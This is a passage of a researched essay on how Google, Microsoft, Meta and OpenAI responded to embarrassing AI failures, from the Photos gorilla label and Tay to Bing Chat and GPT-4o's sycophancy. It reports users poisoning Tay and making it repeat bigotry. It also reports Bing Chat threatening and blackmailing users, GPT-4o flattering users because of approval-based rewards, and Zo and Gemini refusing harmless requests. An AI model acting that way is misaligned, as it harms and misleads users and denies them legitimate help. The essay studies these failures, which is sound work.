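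Blocking the label also prevented users from telling whether the classifier still made the old mistake. The New York Times noted that Google worked on the technology behind the scenes but never let users judge the result. Alciné told the newspaper that he would "forever have no faith in this A.I."

### The same mistake in other products

The photo site Flickr had already made the same mistake in public, but this did not prevent Google's. In May 2015, weeks before Alciné's complaint, Flickr users found that the site's new automatic tags had marked a portrait of a Black man "ape" and "animal".

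The block in Photos did not prevent similar errors in Google's other products either. In April 2020, the German research group AlgorithmWatch tested Google's Vision service, which labels images for businesses, on a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. Kayser-Bril reported in *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* that the service labelled the picture "gun". When the testers laid a salmon-coloured patch over the hand and changed nothing else, the label became "monocular".

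Three days later the "gun" label had gone. Google said it had adjusted the confidence scores so that the service would label a firearm only at higher confidence. This was another patch, since it didn't change how the model recognised guns, but the diagnosis was less certain than in 2015. Google said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones and "no evidence of systemic bias". Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher who tested several images herself, also thought the service might simply be inaccurate. A test on one hand can show that skin colour affected one label, but it would take thousands of hands to show a pattern.

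A year later, animal labels reappeared in a milder form. A Berlin lawyer noticed that his iPhone had filed drawings of dark-skinned people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a test in which Google Vision labelled one of the drawings "Mammals" but did not apply that label to a lighter version. The testers then darkened the skin of other cartoon characters, and in most cases this was enough to get a human labelled as an animal. Kayser-Bril concluded that Google had not dealt with the root cause. The evidence for that broad claim is thin, because the test used only a handful of drawings and an iPhone had also labelled a colleague's white children "Animal". But the result does show that blocking one word does little to prevent similar labels, since Google had blocked "gorilla" in Photos but nobody would have thought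 to block "mammal".

In September 2021, Facebook apologised after its software asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to keep seeing videos about "Primates". It switched off the whole feature that suggested topics. Facebook had at least as many users as Google, and its error was nearly identical to the one Google had publicly apologised for six years earlier. Both companies responded by disabling part of their software.

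A former Google employee told The New York Times that the company's Nest security camera had mistaken some Black people for animals during internal testing, and that engineers rushed to fix the problem before customers had the product. The account comes from a single unnamed source. If it is true, the camera's model had much the same fault as the one in Photos, but this time someone at Google was checking for it.

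### Whether deeper work followed

After 2015, Google took several steps beyond blocking, some of which addressed what had gone wrong. The former employees blamed too little testing by staff. In 2017 a Google employee, Annie Jean-Baptiste, started a side project to have a wider range of people try out products, which later became a formal team. Fortune (2019) reported that the team had only four members but had recruited thousands of Google employees as testers. The former employees also blamed the training images, and Google told The New York Times that it had diversified them. In one such effort in 2019, contractors collecting face scans of people with dark skin reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing".

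Google also employed researchers to find such problems. Mitchell's Ethical AI group dates from 2017, according to The Star's *Google ethical AI group's turmoil began long before public unravelling* (2021). For more than three years, Google held the group up as an example of how seriously it took the subject. The group's co-leader, Timnit Gebru, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper on biases in language models, including one that Google used in its search engine. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google dismissed Mitchell, who had searched her own email for material to support Gebru. Google's head of AI said Mitchell had broken the company's code of conduct.

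Metz also mentions that Google had introduced a review around that time in which lawyers and communications staff vetted research papers. A company that cares about embarrassment has a reason to hire people who find faults before the public does, and also a reason to stop them from publishing what they find. Google seems to have done both. In the cost model, hiring these people lowers the chance of a failure, and stopping them from publishing lowers the chance that anyone hears of it.

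The most substantial later work is the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in May 2022. The Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk designed its ten shades, which people use to record the skin tone of someone in a photograph. Engineers can't find out whether a classifier fails on dark skin until someone has marked which test photographs show dark skin.

Companies had been using the Fitzpatrick scale, which came from dermatology. Its inventor sorted people by how easily they burned so that he could set doses of ultraviolet light. Four of its six types describe "white" skin, with one each for "brown" and "black" (Dave, 2021, *Google searches for new measure of skin tones to curb bias*). Such a coarse category can hide a failure. Suppose that 1,000 test photographs fall into the darkest type, and the classifier gets 20% wrong among the 100 people with the darkest skin and 1% wrong among the other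 900. It makes 29 errors, or 2.9% for the type as a whole, and the engineers may well decide that the model is good enough.

A finer scale helps only if people apply it consistently, which Google's researchers tested in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023). Five professional photographers in the United States and five in India rated the same pictures. For one person, the Americans chose shades between 5 and 7, and the Indians between 3 and 5. The panels were tiny, and the differences between them were statistically significant for only three of the images. But larger groups of trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana also differed by region on average. The combined ratings from all five regions came close to Monk's own, so the researchers recommend at least ten ratings per picture, two from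 each of five regions.

This work passes the first section's test because it would still be useful if Google scrapped Photos. The company released the scale for anyone to use, and Meta's researchers have applied it to a public collection of videos. Google uses the scale to evaluate its face-detection models. This is close to what Zunger had promised seven years earlier, and it addresses a problem close to the one that had spoiled his team's first repair.

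But the people who did the work do not trace it to the gorilla label. Schumann and Olanubi (2023) write in *Consensus and subjectivity of skin tone annotation for ML fairness*, Google's announcement of the photographer study, that the need became apparent in 2018 with Gender Shades, an outside audit of face-analysis software. Monk told the Harvard Gazette (*Teaching algorithms about skin tones*, 2022) that he began in 2019, when his wife was pregnant and the couple wondered what skin tone their child would have. Google's responsible AI team contacted him about other work and learned of the scale later. Florian Koenigsberger, who led a related project to make Google's phone cameras work better on dark skin, told AfroTech that the aftermath of George Floyd's murder in 2020 had been "a wake-up call". Google's *A closer look at the research* describes years of work by its own teams and does not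 mention the incident.

Google also had commercial reasons. Dave points out that by 2021 it was promising that a phone camera could measure a pulse equally well on light and dark skin, and it was preparing a tool to identify skin conditions. It had tested both on the Fitzpatrick scale. A company that sells health features would need to know whether they work on all of its customers even if its photo app had never failed.

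Google's silence about the incident is not strong evidence that it had no influence, since a company launching a product has little wish to remind people of an embarrassing failure. Mitchell's work with the Photos team also shows that the incident had some influence on people who did deeper research. But it was at most one cause among several, and the named causes all came later. Only the apology and the block can be tied to Alciné's complaint with confidence.

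### How autocomplete came to suggest bigotry

Google's search suggestions went wrong for a different reason. When someone starts typing a search, the system finds other people's searches that start the same way and ranks them mainly by how common they are. Language, location and recent news also affect the order. Suppose 1,000 people have recently typed a question starting with "are jews". If 300 of them ended it with "a race", 200 with "white" and 150 with "evil", the next person to type those two words may see all three as suggestions.

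Search suggestions are a poor guide to what people believe. Hardly anyone asks a search engine whether Jews are ordinary people, because few doubt it, so the questions people do type come disproportionately from those who are hostile to Jews or have just encountered a hostile claim about them. Showing a suggestion can also raise its rank. A user who sees "evil" on the list may click on it out of curiosity, and if the system counts that click as another search, the suggestion moves up.

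The Photos model failed at the task its engineers had set, since they wanted it to recognise people. Autocomplete did its task rather well, but Google had set it the wrong task. Google had asked for the most likely ending to a search, but it wanted the most likely ending that it would be willing to show a stranger. More data would not have helped. A filter that recognises hateful endings in general is therefore closer to a root-cause fix for autocomplete than it would be for Photos, because it adds the missing part of the goal.

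### From complaints to written rules

In 2013 the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts published *Why do white people have thin lips?*, a study of the endings Google suggested for questions about social groups. They sorted the suggestions by what each one implied about the group. Questions about Black people and gay people were the most likely to contain negative stereotypes. Baker and Potts worried that people who had never thought of such a question would come across it while searching for something else.

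That October, the United Nations agency for women ran a series of posters in which real Google search suggestions covered women's mouths. The suggested endings for "women should" included "stay at home" and "be slaves", and those for "women shouldn't" included "have rights" and "vote".

By then, a German court had given Google a legal duty to remove some suggestions. A businessman had sued because Google suggested the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud" when people searched for his name. In May 2013 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google did not have to check its suggestions in advance, but had to remove one that violated a person's rights once that person reported it. Such a rule encourages quick removal but gives a company no reason to look for other bad suggestions before somebody complains. It also does little to help a whole religion or sex, which can't easily sue over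 its reputation.

The best-known case came after three years of this publicity. In December 2016 Carole Cadwalladr reported in the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, that Google was completing questions about both Jews and women with the word "evil". According to Computerworld, Google replied that the results did not reflect its own beliefs and were merely a "reflection of the content across the web". It still removed both suggestions within about a day. At first it left one asking whether Muslims were bad, which suggests that its staff were working through the newspaper's examples and not applying a rule.

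In April 2017, Google added a link for reporting offensive autocomplete suggestions and published its rules for removing them. It announced these changes alongside others meant to keep false and offensive pages out of its search results, after a winter of bad press about both problems, so they can't be attributed to the autocomplete story alone. The response was still more general than the one in Photos, because it covered suggestions that nobody had yet complained about and gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

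The cost model may explain the difference, since under it general methods work out better when failures are varied. Photos had one disastrous label and a few related ones, and Google could block them all with almost no loss to users. It couldn't make a similar short list for autocomplete, because people keep typing new things. Google also couldn't simply turn autocomplete off, as Facebook did with its topic suggestions, because by Google's own estimate the feature cuts typing by about a quarter.

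Google's search continued to produce offensive suggestions after the company had written rules against them. In February 2018 a Wired reporter typed in new openings and got "Hitler is my hero" and "white supremacy is good". Google removed some of the examples. Two months later it announced that it was widening its policy from hatred based on listed characteristics, such as race or religion, to any suggestion that people would reasonably see as hateful or prejudiced towards a person or group.

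In 2023, Alina Leidinger and Richard Rogers ran a more systematic test, comparing the suggestions of Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for a long list of social groups. Google and DuckDuckGo suppressed derogatory stereotypes heavily, and Yahoo much less. Across the three, suggestions about religion, sexual orientation and nationality or ethnicity were among the most tightly controlled. Age and gender were the least controlled, and the remaining suggestions included negative stereotypes, ten years after the posters about women. These results only partly fit the idea that companies clean up where the complaints have been loudest.

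## Microsoft from Tay to Bing Chat

Google kept its faulty products running, so outsiders could check years later what had changed. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it in March 2016, but outsiders can compare that launch with the February 2023 launch of another Microsoft chatbot, Bing Chat. If Tay's failure taught Microsoft something general about chatbots, the second launch should have gone better.

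### How Tay worked and how users exploited it

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It already ran XiaoIce, a chatbot in China with about 40 million users, and wanted to know whether the idea would work in a very different culture. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built in a lot of filtering, studied how different groups of users reacted, and stress-tested Tay before putting it on Twitter on 23 March.

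Outsiders know only roughly how Tay learned. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) explain in *Let's Talk About Race* that the software kept adding the text of users' conversations to Tay's main database and learning from it. A user who typed a slur could therefore affect what Tay wrote to strangers, whereas a slur typed to a chatbot with fixed weights affects only that conversation.

This design gave small groups a lot of influence over rare topics. Suppose that 100,000 people talked to Tay about pop music and 50 mentioned the Holocaust. Forty trolls would hardly have changed its replies about music, but if they were among those 50, they would have supplied four-fifths of what users told it about the Holocaust.

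Users could also simply type "repeat after me", and Tay would post their words. According to ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, it is still unclear whether engineers built this function or Tay learned it from users. People from 4chan, a message board notorious for organised harassment, were among those who exploited Tay. Tay soon denied the Holocaust and insulted a prominent female game developer. Fortune (2016) quoted a tweet that said Hitler "would have done a better job than the monkey we have now".

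Tay sometimes gave offensive replies to people who hadn't tried to provoke them. When a writer for MIT Technology Review doubted that Tay could summarise a Wikipedia entry, it answered with a remark about Taylor Swift and rape. Trolls may already have filled the database by then, or Tay may have been capable of such replies from the start, and one tweet isn't enough to tell which.

Microsoft took Tay offline after about 16 hours. The company first said that some of Tay's responses were "inappropriate" and that it was making adjustments. The same day, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Lee published his apology. He still described a coordinated attack on one vulnerability, but took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He promised that Tay would return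 only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious users. Five days later, staff accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Whether Microsoft should have foreseen it

Lee also wrote that a company can't predict every misuse without learning from mistakes, often in public. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, rejected this as an excuse. They pointed out that software that changes in response to its users can always behave in ways its developers never tested. All such software therefore has this weakness, and Lee was wrong to treat it as a single flaw that engineers had overlooked. Developers can know that something will go wrong even if they can't know what, and should limit the damage before release. The three had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011.

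Miller and colleagues considered the defence that Microsoft had at least shut Tay down quickly. They thought it unclear whether Microsoft had acted because of the tweets or because of the outcry about them. They also thought staff should have checked Tay's output during the first day, so that the public never saw an offensive tweet. The attackers wouldn't then have known whether their efforts were working and might have given up.

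Checking every reply would have been expensive and would have made a chatbot designed for quick banter very slow, but Microsoft had cheaper options. Miller and colleagues wanted the company to control what Tay learned from at first and to use people who had agreed to take part. They also called for review boards like those that approve university experiments on people, for developers to be open about what they don't know, and for longer testing than ordinary software gets.

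Other specialists thought Microsoft had missed even the standard precautions. Twitter bot makers were astonished that it had apparently not used a blacklist of words the bot must never post, which would have stopped several of the most notorious tweets. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson (2016) wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because others in the field were already doing better, though she gave it credit for taking responsibility for the mistake.

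Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, nearly accepted part of this criticism. He told Quartz in September 2016 that Tay had been a prototype, not a product, but that the media no longer made that distinction. He also said Microsoft was learning when to try a system on a different body of text first and watch what happened. Miller and colleagues recommended a very similar controlled start a year later.

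### Zo and the topics it would not discuss

Microsoft was more cautious with Tay's successor, Zo. It kept Zo off Twitter and at first confined it to Kik, a messaging app with a much smaller audience, according to Entrepreneur. It also programmed Zo to avoid politics and religion.

Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes a test of this rule. When the writer mentioned being bullied, Zo responded sympathetically and asked what had happened. But when the writer mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, Zo said it had no interest in chatting about religion. The rule was meant to prevent another Tay, but it led Zo to turn away a member of a group that bigots often target. Microsoft responded that it was developing Zo "safely and respectfully", with checks and balances.

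The rule also failed to keep Zo off the subject. In 2017 the chatbot told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was "very violent". Microsoft said it had taken action to eliminate this kind of behaviour.

Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, described real blacklists with the same faults as the word filter on Pip, the imaginary travel chatbot. People who write blacklists often include the stem of an insult to catch its variants, but this also blocks harmless words. The creator of one widely available blacklist said he was willing to block words such as "Pakistan" to miss fewer slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues objected that this removes a whole country and its people from the conversation.

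A blacklist also misses insults that contain no listed word. The researchers told Zo that they loved A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian hip-hop group whose members descend from the Cayuga and Ojibway peoples, then asked it to look the group up and say what it thought. Zo replied "Choctaw", the name of a people from a different part of North America. The researchers suspected that the software had associated the band with Indigenous nations in general and retrieved the name of one at random. No list would block "Choctaw", because the word itself is inoffensive, but as a reply it treats distinct peoples as interchangeable.

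The researchers proposed collecting conversations in which people discuss race well, in many languages and dialects, and training chatbots on them. They also suggested that a chatbot pass topics outside its competence to a more specialised chatbot. Better training text would address the cause more directly than Zo's rule did, since Tay had learned from whatever users typed. The researchers' criticism of the blacklist was sound, but they were probably too optimistic in saying that the work needed only money and labour, not new science, because better examples don't guarantee that a model trained on them will respond sensibly.

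### What Microsoft built, and whether Tay was the reason

Microsoft also built an organisation to oversee its AI work, but it is much harder to say whether Tay led to this. On 30 March 2016, the day of Tay's accidental return, Nadella listed ethical principles for AI in a keynote speech. He said technology should get "the best of humanity not the worst", according to NDTV (2016). Companies plan speeches at major events well in advance, and one week is very little time to write a set of principles, so the principles may predate Tay even though the line sounds like a response to it.

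About three months after Tay, Nadella set out his ideas about AI in an article for Slate. Microsoft usually starts its own account of this history with that article. Microsoft's *Emerging AI Trends and Responsible AI* (2023) puts it first in a timeline that omits Tay, and slides that Microsoft (2025) presented at an Indonesian university also begin with it.

Nadella gave Tay some of the credit. Within six months of Tay, he told Quartz that one of his "biggest learnings" was that AI must withstand attacks on the text it learns from, just as websites must withstand floods of fake traffic. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that the episode had "really influenced our design principles", as Shepherd reported in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He had already made the same point to Quartz, so he didn't invent it for the book, although promoting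 the book gave him a reason to present a fiasco as a useful lesson.

#### The Aether committee

Microsoft's first permanent body for these questions was Aether, a committee of engineers, researchers, lawyers and others who advise the company's leaders. Its co-founder, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, says it began in 2016, while Microsoft says 2017. By 2019 it had more than 100 employees as members, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics* (2019).

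In *Aether Committee*, Horvitz writes that the founders wanted to bring experts from across the company together to recommend policies. He does not mention Tay. The committee's main early achievement was a review of "sensitive uses", required for any product with a significant chance of causing serious injury, affecting someone's legal position or access to things like jobs and credit, or restricting human rights. Horvitz reports that these reviews led Microsoft to decline or limit some deals with customers.

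A bigoted entertainment chatbot might have qualified for review, since the list of human rights includes dignity and freedom from discrimination. But the criteria mostly fit organisations such as banks or police forces that use AI to make decisions about people. If Tay had been the main reason for the programme, we would expect the criteria to include more about offensive speech and manipulation by users.

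#### The Office of Responsible AI and its Standard

Aether could only advise. In 2019 Microsoft created the Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and took over the sensitive-use reviews. The strongest evidence that Tay mattered comes from the office's head, Natasha Crampton. According to CCS Insight's *Microsoft Seeks Responsible AI*, she described both Tay and the 2018 problems that Microsoft's face-analysis software had with some skin tones as instrumental. Crampton had direct knowledge of the office's work, but she named two failures, and the face-analysis problems came much closer to the office's creation.

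The office also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, which sets out steps that product teams must follow to apply Microsoft's principles. Microsoft finished a first version in 2019 and was still piloting the Standard in 2020, four years after Tay. It finished a second version in 2022. ITPro's 2020 feature calls the office's policies safeguards against another Tay, but that is the journalist's description. In an interview for the feature, Crampton compared the office's work to Microsoft's earlier efforts on privacy and security.

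MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?* infers that Tay also prompted Microsoft's guidelines for conversational bots. This is plausible because the guidelines cover the kind of product that failed. Microsoft's training course *Prepare for the implications of responsible AI* still uses Tay as an example of a threat.

This suggests that Tay made Microsoft's managers take the subject more seriously and gave them an example to use in arguments. Microsoft might still have created such bodies without Tay. Google set up its Ethical AI group in 2017, at about the same time as Aether, without ever having released a chatbot like Tay. The bodies count as alignment effort because reviewers can change how a product behaves, and a written standard outlasts any one product. But they mainly apply rules to systems other people have built, and do less to find new ways of making those systems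 behave well.

### Bing Chat

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. It opened the chatbot to people on a waiting list and soon had a million testers.

Bing Chat was openly hostile to some users. It compared O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter who had asked about its past mistakes, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s, according to his article *Is Bing too belligerent?* It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, then deleted the messages, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). Calling itself Sydney, its internal codename, it told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that it loved him and that he didn't love his wife. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake,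 it gave him sensible advice, then started talking about love again.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, published about a week after the launch, offered two explanations. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both are plausible because a language model produces likely continuations of the text so far, and a page of accusations is likely to be followed by another accusation.

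Bing could also search the web while it answered. Marvin von Hagen, a German student, had posted Bing's confidential rules on Twitter five days before Bing called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Searches may have brought such posts, and news stories about Bing's errors, into the text the model was continuing. If so, the bad publicity itself would have made Bing's behaviour worse.

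Microsoft's account was still incomplete. O'Brien found the chatbot defensive after a handful of questions, far fewer than 15. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told him it was "disingenuous" to treat the problem as one of tone, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. Narayanan said OpenAI had done a decent job of filtering ChatGPT, and he found it bizarre that Microsoft had removed those protections. He inferred the removal from how the two products behaved, but the comparison suggests that known methods could have prevented much of the hostility.

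#### The turn limit

On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It said that most people found their answers within five questions and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has some hard daily and session turn limits*. The software cleared the text after each conversation so that the model started afresh.

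The limit was a patch that kept the model out of long conversations, where it most often misbehaved, without changing how it would behave in them. The chatbot also began to refuse many questions with a stock apology, much as Zo had refused to discuss religion. Microsoft started relaxing the limit almost immediately, raising it to six questions per conversation and 60 per day on 21 February, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

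Microsoft's Bing team soon also let users choose between more precise and more creative answers. It said it had improved behaviour that constrained replies unnecessarily or made them seem "defensive or adversarial". This may have been a more fundamental fix, but the team didn't explain what it had changed.

Microsoft defended the launch. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, called the disturbing conversations "literally a handful of examples" in NPR's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). He argued that a company can find only some problems in a laboratory and must then test with customers. Lee had made nearly the same argument after Tay. The argument is true of any complicated product, but Tay had given Microsoft good reason to expect that users would try to provoke its next chatbot.

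Microsoft had delayed the product, but for a different reason. Jordi Ribas, who ran Bing, told O'Brien that the company had the technology for more than a year but found it too inaccurate for search. Microsoft also tested a prototype in India. O'Brien could not determine how much the company knew about the chatbot's aggression before the launch.

### The ethics team

On 6 March 2023, less than a month after the Bing launch, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reported that Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in October 2022, leaving about seven.

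Platformer obtained a recording of the October meeting. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Nadella and the chief technology officer were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused because "the pressures remain the same". Most of the reduction therefore came before Bing Chat's public failures, and Microsoft still cut the remaining seven team members afterward.

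The potential revenue helps explain Microsoft's hurry. The company told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. If an early launch won a percentage point three months sooner, Microsoft would gain an extra $500 million in revenue. That is far more than the $90 million a three-month delay cost Pip's owner in the earlier example.

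The team had also warned Microsoft directly about risks to its reputation. In a 2022 memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that could imitate living artists almost perfectly, it warned of artists' complaints, bad publicity and damage to Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking requests that named living artists and setting up a marketplace to sell those artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the memo's concerns, but there were no reports that it had delayed the launch.

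Fortune (2023) wrote that the cut could easily be read as "the removal of bothersome friction" during intense competition. Microsoft gave its fullest reply that May, in a post by Crampton. She wrote that the final cut affected seven people and that the company had moved others on the team into product design groups, where she thought they would be more effective. Nearly 350 people were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time, and the number had grown since 2017.

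By her figures, Microsoft did not abandon the subject, since seven people are about 5% of 129. But she gave no earlier totals, so her post doesn't show whether the work was keeping pace with the company's AI products. Spreading specialists among product groups may help them influence designs but make it harder for them to object to a launch. One laid-off employee told Platformer that the cut left a gap in the overall design of AI products.

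### How much of the lesson survived

Microsoft retained the narrow lesson Nadella drew from Tay, that AI must resist people who corrupt the text it learns from. Users had taught Tay bigotry, but there is no sign that they gave Bing Chat a lasting habit of it. Microsoft also began with a waiting list this time. But it either forgot the broader lesson, that a company should find out how a chatbot behaves under provocation before the public does, or put speed ahead of it.

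Microsoft's oversight bodies also survived. Horvitz writes that Aether's experts studied GPT-4 before its release and advised product teams months ahead, which is more scrutiny than anyone has described for Tay. The fourth of the five steps from embarrassment to lasting alignment work has some support, because managers funded new work and two of them partly credited Tay. The evidence for the last step is much weaker, because although the work was still going seven years after the scandal, it did not stop Microsoft from releasing a chatbot that threatened people.

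The evidence that bad publicity harmed Bing also looks weak. In early March, after weeks of stories about the chatbot's threats and declarations of love, Microsoft reported that Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since the relaunch. Bing might have gained more users with a better-behaved chatbot, but managers who saw those figures had little reason to think they had launched too soon.

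A later account suggests that embarrassment did make Microsoft cautious in another way. Siegler relates that a former manager of Copilot, Microsoft's later AI assistant, told Businessweek that old humiliations had left the company with something like post-traumatic stress, which kept it from taking bigger risks. The manager traced this back to Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft's office software that became a running joke. This is one unnamed person's impression, but if it is right, the fear of ridicule affected which features Microsoft was willing to offer, which is different from paying for research into why its models misbehave.

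## Chatbot and image-generator embarrassments since 2022

Since late 2022, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI have all had embarrassments similar to Microsoft's recent one with a chatbot. Each failure made international news within days, so the four companies faced roughly comparable publicity, but they responded very differently.

### Galactica

Meta released Galactica, a set of language models for scientists, on 15 November 2022. The largest had 120 billion weights, according to *Galactica's dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025). Meta had trained the models on text that included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised their ability to summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. Users of the public demo soon posted examples of scholarly-looking nonsense, some of it offensive.

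This fault, now usually called hallucination, arises because a model produces likely text, and a sentence with a surname, a date and a reference is likely in a scientific article whether or not the reference exists. Training on papers teaches a model scientists' style as well as their findings, so its errors can look like scholarship.

Meta closed the Galactica demo on 17 November. In a statement reproduced in *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), the team thanked people for their feedback but gave no reason for the closure. Snoswell and Burgess (2022) noted in *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* that the code stayed online. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the critics and complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it".

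A year later, Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that people had judged a research project as if it were a finished product, and that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. Two weeks after Meta closed the demo, OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also hallucinated, but OpenAI had warned users about this when it announced the product, and ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. The different outcomes suggest that the damage from hallucination depends partly on what a company has led people to expect.

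Galactica did change how Meta released its next language model. When Meta launched Llama in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. Asked why, LeCun said that when Meta had made Galactica available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". Few executives have linked a decision so plainly to an earlier embarrassment. But the form limited who could see Llama's mistakes and did not make them rarer, so in the cost model it lowered *v* and left *p* unchanged.

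The restriction also didn't last. Within about a week, someone posted a link to Llama's weights on 4chan, and in July Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use. Pineau said that Meta had learned to publish a guide to responsible use with its models and had applied other lessons to the next generation, but she described no technical fix.

### Gemini's images of people

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google stopped Gemini from drawing people on 22 February.

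Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of search and advertising, explained the cause the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures. Google also wanted a request for football players to produce people of more than one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

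Google did not publish the details of its tuning, but a rule that adds variety whenever the user has not named an ethnicity would explain the pictures. Such a rule would treat a request for "someone walking a dog", where varied pictures are sensible, the same as a request for "a German soldier in 1943", where history largely settles the person's ethnicity. It would also be a patch, because it would correct a generator's tendency to draw one kind of person without training it to recognize when a mixture makes sense.

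Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, better launch processes, and stronger evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave (NPR report, carried by Michigan Public, 2024). Critics had asked Microsoft for similar measures after Tay. Pichai's promises covered future products as well as Gemini, but outsiders could not check whether Google kept them.

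Google began letting Gemini draw people again in late August 2024, starting with paying customers and using a newer model. The pause had lasted six months, while the block on gorilla labels in Google Photos stayed for years. Few users miss that label, but an image generator that can't draw people is hard to sell, so Google needed a better fix than a permanent block.

The relaunch caused no comparable controversy, which is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, because a historically absurd picture generated in a private conversation becomes a public failure only if somebody shares it. Raghavan had refused to promise that Gemini would not produce embarrassing results again.

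### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as single-mindedly pursuing human approval, often by flattering or agreeing with the user. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

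OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the most detailed account of a failure that any of the four companies gave. The software developer Willison (2025) called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good engineering report on a service failure.

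When OpenAI trains a chatbot by reinforcement learning, it scores each answer by combining several signals, including whether the answer is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the primary signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

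A simplified example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6. Users' thumbs give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs have weight *w* in the total and the primary signal has the rest, the scores are:

- frank answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w
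- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

Flattery scores higher than frankness once *w*, the weight on the new signals, exceeds one-third. An engineer who adds the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.2 sees no problem, because frankness still wins by 0.74 to 0.66. A second engineer separately tests another signal that favours flattery just as much, also at 0.2, and gets the same result. When the company combines the two changes, the new signals have a total weight of 0.4, and flattery wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

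OpenAI's tests missed the model's sycophancy partly because they, like its training, relied on user approval. Before a release, the company tries a new model on a small group of users and measures, among other things, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test. OpenAI had no release test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but managers launched it anyway because the users who tried it liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

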